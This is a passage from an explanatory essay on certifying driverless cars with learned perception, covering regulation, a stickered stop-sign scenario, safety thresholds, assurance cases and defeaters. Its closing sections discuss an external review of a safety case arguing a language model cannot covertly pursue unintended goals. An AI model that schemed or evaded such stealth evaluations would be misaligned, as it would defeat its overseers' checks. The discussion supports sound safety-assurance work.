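| United States | Maker certifies its own vehicle | Federal standards and no unreasonable risk | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

These regimes manage the consequences of perception errors without requiring proof that the errors won't happen. The EU regulation lists false and missed detections among the hazards, and the maker has to explain how the vehicle stays safe when they occur. Officials then limit the harm by restricting where the vehicle may drive, testing how it behaves as a whole, auditing the company and watching the fleet. (In the United States, the maker mostly sets the restrictions and runs the tests.)

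This resembles the dependability view of Bloomfield and Rushby, except that they would want a conventional backup guard. The EU regulation requires the maker to address fallbacks in its safety concept, but mentions separate backup systems and diverse components only as examples. A maker could therefore, in principle, win approval for a vehicle whose safety depends mostly on one learned perception system, if the authority found the rest of the evidence convincing.

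### What happens after a misread sign

Suppose a driverless shuttle with EU approval takes a stickered stop sign for a speed limit sign and drives straight across the junction.

If the shuttle misreads a sign at an empty junction, the authorities may never find out. The shuttle has to record events such as emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures and minimal-risk stops. Misreading a sign with high confidence triggers none of these, so the mandatory record contains no entry for the mistake. The manufacturer will learn of it only if it collects more data than the regulation requires the vehicle to store, or if a passenger, another driver or the police report it.

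If the shuttle hits a car and somebody needs medical help, the maker must notify the approval authority, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission "without delay". The vehicle's record now includes the time, position and software version, and officials can request the data behind the maker's report. They may still struggle to establish the cause, because the mandatory entries do not include how the network classified the sign.

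The maker then investigates. If it finds a new and significant safety problem and changes the vehicles to fix it, it must report this within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. Each approved software version has an identifier, so officials can tell which vehicles have the new one. If the maker fails to deal with a major breach of the safety rules, the authority must withdraw the certificate for the maker's safety management system, and the vehicle may then lose its approval. EU vehicle law also allows authorities to order a recall.

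In the United States, a recall is often the first formal step the public hears about. For a software fault, it usually consists of a defect notice and a free update, as in Waymo's recall after its cars entered construction zones. The notice publicly describes the fault and lists the number of affected vehicles, which an ordinary update would not do. The maker does not have to prove that the new software handles every such scene, though NHTSA can investigate again if the failures continue.

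While the maker works on a fix, every other shuttle with the same software may misread the same sign. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that the next phase of the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan could at least specify who decides to ground the vehicles and how quickly.

### How safe is safe enough?

A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one, but not necessarily a much higher one. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted people do 5% of the driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times that of the careful drivers, so a car that matched the careful ones would crash about 31% less often than average.

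Officials also have to decide how skilled this driver should be. According to the UK government, the Dutch approval authority is considering setting the standard for lane-keeping systems fairly high, at a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Families for Safe Streets, an American group of crash victims and bereaved relatives, proposes a much stricter standard, under which driverless cars would have to be ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any domain. By Waymo's own figures, injury crashes are about 5.6 times rarer for its cars than for its human benchmark, so they would not meet the first condition on that measure. They would meet it for crashes with a serious injury or a death, which are about 19 times rarer.

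The second condition matters because an average can hide a bad fault. If 1% of human drivers' crashes happen in one kind of scene, a car that crashes five times as often as they do there, but about one-twentieth as often everywhere else, would still crash only a tenth as often overall. A network that misreads one type of sign could have this kind of record.

Checking every domain takes a lot of driving, however. If a domain makes up 1% of all driving and is about as dangerous as the rest, Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles there without a death, so a fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles overall. Using injury crashes instead makes this more practical. At Waymo's human benchmark, about 800,000 miles in the domain without an injury crash would be enough, or 80 million miles overall. Someone also has to decide how finely to divide driving into domains, because with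 enough of them, even a very safe car will look worse than human drivers in a few by chance.

The EU's requirement to avoid extra risk in each relevant scenario already resembles the group's second condition, but the EU lets manufacturers use simulations and analysis to support the claim that they meet it. The strength of that claim therefore depends on how closely the simulator matches real roads.

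The main argument against a higher bar is that it would delay cars that are already safer than people. The UK government makes this argument and adds that a stricter British standard would impose requirements on makers beyond the UN rules. When an earlier government consulted on the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. Companies have also objected that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, but the tenfold target is measurable. The argument about delay depends on how far current cars are from that target. Judging by Waymo's figures, the best seem fairly close, but a newcomer with few miles could not show that it met the target before entering the market.

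### An experiment on the public

Eriksson objects to how European approval handles such gaps in the evidence. He builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm works: companies keep it secret, most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to follow how learned models work. Eriksson extends this to behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open environment and that nobody can fully inspect in a laboratory.

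In his account, the EU regulation responds by limiting the conditions in which a vehicle may operate, testing the whole system in set scenarios, and moving much of the testing onto roads and into the period after sale. This last change removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and deploying it. Approval never resolves the uncertainty, because makers and officials keep adjusting the technology and the rules while the public are subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

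The regulation's text largely supports this description. Each year the manufacturer must show that vehicles in service perform consistently with what the authority assessed before sale, so the approval is partly a prediction that is later tested on the road. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation that supports the UN rules, similarly calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

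Defenders of this approach can reply that only driving on public roads can produce a crash rate and reveal the scenes that nobody thought to test. Keeping the first fleets small limits the harm from faults discovered this way. Suppose a hidden fault injures someone once every 100,000 hours of driving and takes two weeks to find and fix. In that time, 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would injure two or three people, while 150,000 vehicles would injure about 250.

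This is a good reason to deploy in stages, but it doesn't fully answer Eriksson. People who join a medical trial normally consent, whereas a pedestrian can't opt out of sharing the street with a driverless shuttle. Learner drivers impose risks on pedestrians too, but one learner's blind spot affects one car, not a whole fleet. Medical researchers also usually set a threshold for failure in advance, such as the 20% margin in the Swedish mammography trial. The EU regulation sets no crash rate at which a fleet must shrink or stop. Regulators could set one without waiting for better technology, and it would make the experiment considerably easier to defend.

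### Who checks the maker's evidence?

In every regime, the maker supplies most of the evidence. In the EU, the approval authority or a technical service, often a private testing company, confirms it through "targeted spot checks and tests". The maker submits a description of the vehicle and its safety concept. It keeps the more sensitive material, including the hazard analysis and detailed test results, but must let the authority inspect it, for instance at the maker's offices. Independent researchers generally can't see this material, which includes the most important evidence.

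The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in the car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and to understand the link with cybersecurity, but it does not mention expertise in machine learning. An assessor without that expertise might accept a sign reader's 95% test score without asking how many other networks the maker had trained and discarded.

Under the UN rules, authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But because countries recognise each other's approvals, usually only one authority will do so. GlobalAutoRegs records that Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence also apply to countries that merely accept another's approval, and Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the country that grants it. Manufacturers will have some reason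 to apply wherever the checks are lightest, and a mistaken approval there could put the vehicle on the road in dozens of countries. The Commission's October proposals would harmonise the audits, which should reduce this risk.

American officials have no approval file to inspect. NHTSA can demand documents once it opens an investigation, as it did with Tesla, but by then the vehicles are already in use. Britain plans an independent investigation function and powers to require data from companies, though the government is still working out how to use them.

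EU authorities could test perception more rigorously under their existing powers. The regulation requires vehicles to detect and respond to traffic signs, and it lets authorities test any performance requirement themselves. An inspector could put up stop signs at the test site with stickers on them that the manufacturer has never seen, and watch what the vehicle does.

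## How is the evidence combined into one argument?

An assurance case combines the evidence into a single argument that other people can check. For example, a vehicle may pass a test by stopping at a sign that an inspector has put stickers on. The certifier must weigh that result against test miles, simulations, proofs and audits, each of which concerns a different part of the problem.

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the sign reader works in rain". Evidence is what somebody observed or measured. The argument explains, step by step, why the evidence supports the lower claims and why those support the top one. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want every step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be too. This makes engineers write down assumptions they might otherwise leave unsaid.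 For example, if they argue that a car is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, they also need a claim that the list is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what a test measured from the claim it is used to support. "The network read 96% of 5,000 test signs correctly" is a measurement. The claim might be something like "the network will read at least 95% of signs in service correctly", which follows only if the test signs resemble the ones in service.

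Many safety standards instead use a table that matches each level of risk to a list of development measures. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, object that these standards don't state why the measures are enough, so an auditor can't easily tell when those reasons no longer apply. At the strictest level, the target is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas they put the error rate of typical learned classifiers between one in ten and one in 1,000. In an assurance case, a maker can admit such an error rate and argue that the rest of the system makes up for it. The maker also has to state the argument's assumptions, for example that workers' clothes don't hide their body heat from the infrared camera used to find them.

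### Three kinds of doubt

A defeater is a stated reason for doubting part of the case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, explain the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is really a bat.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is still too young.

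Suppose a carmaker cites a passed test as evidence that its car stops at stop signs. A video of the car driving through a stop sign would rebut the claim. Finding that the test used an older version of the network would undermine the evidence. Even if the test was sound, its use of only clean signs would undercut the inference from the test to the street, where signs can be dirty.

### A case for the stop sign

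The following case is hypothetical. Its top claim is that, within the vehicle's operating domain, misreading a stop sign does not cause it to enter a junction dangerously. To be testable, the claim needs a definition of "dangerously", which here means that another road user has to brake hard or swerve, or that there is a collision.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
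| Map and memory | The car already knows where the stop signs are | Surveys that compare the map with the road | A road crew has put up a sign that is not on the map yet (rebutting) |
| Sign reading | The network reads the sign during the approach | Tests on new images, with records of how developers trained the network | Nobody chose the test signs to fool the network (undercutting) |
| Cross traffic | The car detects anyone it might hit and gives way | Simulations checked against the true scene, then track tests | Buildings hide the other road until it is too late to stop (rebutting) |
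| Speed limit near junctions | The car slows down unless the map gives it priority | Braking tests and a proof about the speed controller | The map is out of date, so the car keeps its speed (rebutting) |
| Guard | Conventional software brakes for anything in the way | A proof about the software, and tests with injected faults | The proof covers stationary obstacles, not crossing traffic (undercutting) |
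| Monitoring in service | The maker finds misreadings and corrects them | Logs of disagreements between map and network, and police reports | A confident misreading at an empty junction may leave no record (undermining) |

The map can correct a misreading, and detecting cross traffic can make one harmless. Monitoring can't prevent the first dangerous entry, so that branch supports only the claim that the same fault will not keep causing dangerous entries.

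Suppose a stop sign that is on the map has stickers on it. The case can no longer rely on its sign-reading branch, because the evidence for that branch came from ordinary signs. Memory doesn't help if the car misreads the sign from the first frame. But the stickers don't alter the map, so the car still slows down for the stop sign, as long as its designers did not allow the network's output to override the map. The stickers don't hide the cross traffic either, so the case still holds without the sign-reading branch. The mismatch between the network and the map also leaves a record for the maker.

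A stickered sign is much worse if it went up only last week. Suppose the car's road used to have priority and the map still says it does. The map shows no stop sign, and the speed limit doesn't apply. Monitoring finds no disagreement, because the network doesn't detect a stop sign either. The sticker and the old map together defeat four branches, and the only remaining protections are the detection of cross traffic and a guard that wasn't designed for this case.

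Whether the car detects cross traffic in time to stop also depends on the speed limit. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 35 from 45 mph. If buildings hide the other road until the car is 10 metres away, even perfect detection comes too late at 45 mph.

The maker could repair the case by making the car slow down wherever it can't see far enough along the other road, whatever the map shows. Lidar can measure how far the view extends without recognising any objects, so neither the sticker nor the old map would defeat that branch of the argument. However, the car would sometimes slow down where it has priority, which would annoy the drivers behind it and might cause rear-end collisions.

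### How confident should a certifier be?

Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means the engineers have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. The engineers check whether the logic holds, how probable the claims are, whether the argument withstands deliberate attempts to refute it, and how much harm the remaining doubts could cause. Some doubts may stay open, but somebody has to identify them and accept the risk. The new stickered sign would be one such doubt if the maker decided against the repair.

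Goodenough and colleagues propose measuring confidence in a claim by counting how many specific doubts about it have been resolved. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, which rests on a design review and on logs without user errors. They list six doubts, including that the reviewers might have examined an old design. They treat four as resolved, leaving the doubts that the test users or the conditions of use might have been atypical. They therefore express confidence as "4 out of 6", which is not a probability.

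The count is easy to misuse. If the maker adds 14 trivial doubts and resolves them all, the score rises to 18 out of 20, even though the two serious doubts are still unresolved. Goodenough and colleagues themselves care mainly about the unresolved doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) adds that the method doesn't define how much confidence should grow when a doubt is resolved.

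Confidence in the argument can also be expressed as a probability, which looks more precise. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a small fragment of a safety case. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be only 70%. They expect such high figures to be very hard to justify, and a full case has many more parts. They also tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily right.

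Multiplying the confidence in each part assumes that the doubts are independent. If the doubts share a cause, the parts tend to fail together, so the product is too pessimistic when every part has to hold. It is safer to add up the doubts. Seven doubts of 5% leave at least 65% confidence, however the doubts are related.

When branches back each other up, treating their doubts as independent makes confidence too high rather than too low. Suppose any one of three branches would be enough, and there is a 10% doubt about each. Multiplying the doubts gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail, or 99.9% confidence. But if half of each doubt comes from a cause that would defeat all three, that chance is about 5%, fifty times as high.

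The same thing happens with failure rates. In the stop-sign case, suppose the map misses one stop sign in 1,000, the network misses one in 100, and the speed limit fails to apply at one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one unprotected approach in 100 million. But if the speed limit fails exactly where the map is out of date, those two branches count as one, and the rate is one in 100,000. If somebody has also put stickers on every new sign, so that the network misses them all, the rate is one in 1,000.

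*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose safety argument contained this mistake. The drone combined radio signals from other aircraft with radar and cameras, and the argument relied on this combination for redundancy. When the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. Lapses in the system's confidence delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights.

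### Finding the flaws

There is little direct evidence about how many flaws reviewers catch. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes manual review as slow and laborious, partly because reviewers first have to find the argument in documents that can run to hundreds of pages. The people who write a case may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what outsiders can find. It examined a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model made by Google DeepMind. The case argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six people spent about four person-months on the review. Each first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that they would not all think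 along the same lines.

One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers rebutted this with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers also found that the case did not define "severe harm", and that its stealth tests were not fully independent of each other, so counting them overstated the evidence.

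These are serious flaws, but the review doesn't show how many others the team missed. Bloomfield also helped develop the method the team used, so the review isn't an independent test of it.

Researchers could measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting known ones in a case. Two reviewers working separately can also give a rough estimate. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has then found half of the first one's flaws. If the second reviewer's 15 are also half of all the flaws, the case has about 30, of which the two together have found 25. This estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

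#### Catalogues and language models

A list of common defeaters can remind reviewers what to look for. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched 20 years of literature and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories: faulty logic, operating context, invalid evidence, requirements, system structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty. The stickered sign is a deliberate attack, but it also casts doubt on the evidence from clean signs, so a reviewer could find it by considering either attacks or invalid evidence. The list comes from only ten papers because few companies publish their assurance cases. Gohar and colleagues warn that reviewers who stick to the categories may overlook new defeaters.

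Their 2026 paper proposes a card for each defeater. The card records who raised it, which claim it affects, when it applies, what the engineers did about it and what should prompt them to review it. Many defeaters in the literature are too vague to act on and amount to "Unless it doesn't work", as Gohar and colleagues put it. A card for the stop-sign case would have to specify how the map could be out of date and for how long.

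Language models can produce candidate defeaters quickly. Early tests include *CoDefeater* (2024), which tried this on two cases, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). In 2025 Gohar and colleagues judged that such tools covered only some kinds of defeater and that their output was sometimes fabricated. Models have improved a lot since then, so the early results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

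Sorting the output may be the harder problem. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) used 171 model-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Human reviewers scored each defeater's components 0 if missing, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. The study examined how far the reviewers agreed, then tried to automate the scoring. Automation could save reviewers time, but a list of high-scoring defeaters could still omit an important one.

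### The Nimrod

The most damaging criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually know the conclusion before they start. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers.

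According to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of how often an aircraft type crashes, but much weaker evidence that it has no dangerous dormant faults. The authors took it as a reason to stop looking for such faults. A company whose driverless cars have a good record over hundreds of millions of miles could easily make the same mistake.

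The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but independent review is not enough if the reviewer shares the assumption that the system is safe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set out to show that the system they were reviewing was not safe to deploy. They wrote three "counter-cases", arguments against the original case with their own claims and evidence. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised a culture of "paper safety" and repeated the Nimrod review's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". A new name won't change much by itself, but requiring authors to describe the risks makes it harder for them to justify leaving any out.

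Authors can also search for defeaters themselves. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for them to record each one in the case, along with their response, so that a reviewer can see which doubts they considered. This can become another formality. Gohar and colleagues call the dishonest version "defeater hacking", in which authors list doubts they can easily answer and leave out the serious ones. A reviewer should therefore write a separate list before reading the authors' list.

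Incidents raise doubts that the argument's authors did not select themselves. When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, the incidents rebutted any claim that the cars handled such zones safely, whatever the earlier evidence had been. In the stop-sign case, the maker could look for failures before a crash happens. Each time a new stop sign is added to the map, a program could search the driving logs for cars that had already passed it without stopping. This would expose misreadings that left no record of a disagreement at the time, and the engineers could then reopen every branch of the argument that relied on the map.

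### General-purpose language models

The stop-sign case starts from a known hazard on known kinds of road. Makers of a general-purpose language model have no such starting point, because the hazards depend on what people use the model for. The same model may suggest recipes for one customer and write hospital software for another. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that nobody can fix these uses in advance, so they begin by asking what the system is. For the hospital software, engineers can answer that question and build a fairly ordinary case around that use, with the model as an untrusted component.

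Google DeepMind's case tried to cover the model itself by arguing that it lacked certain abilities. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The argument may also soon stop being valid, because it relies partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation, and developers have commercial reasons to improve that awareness, which makes a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.
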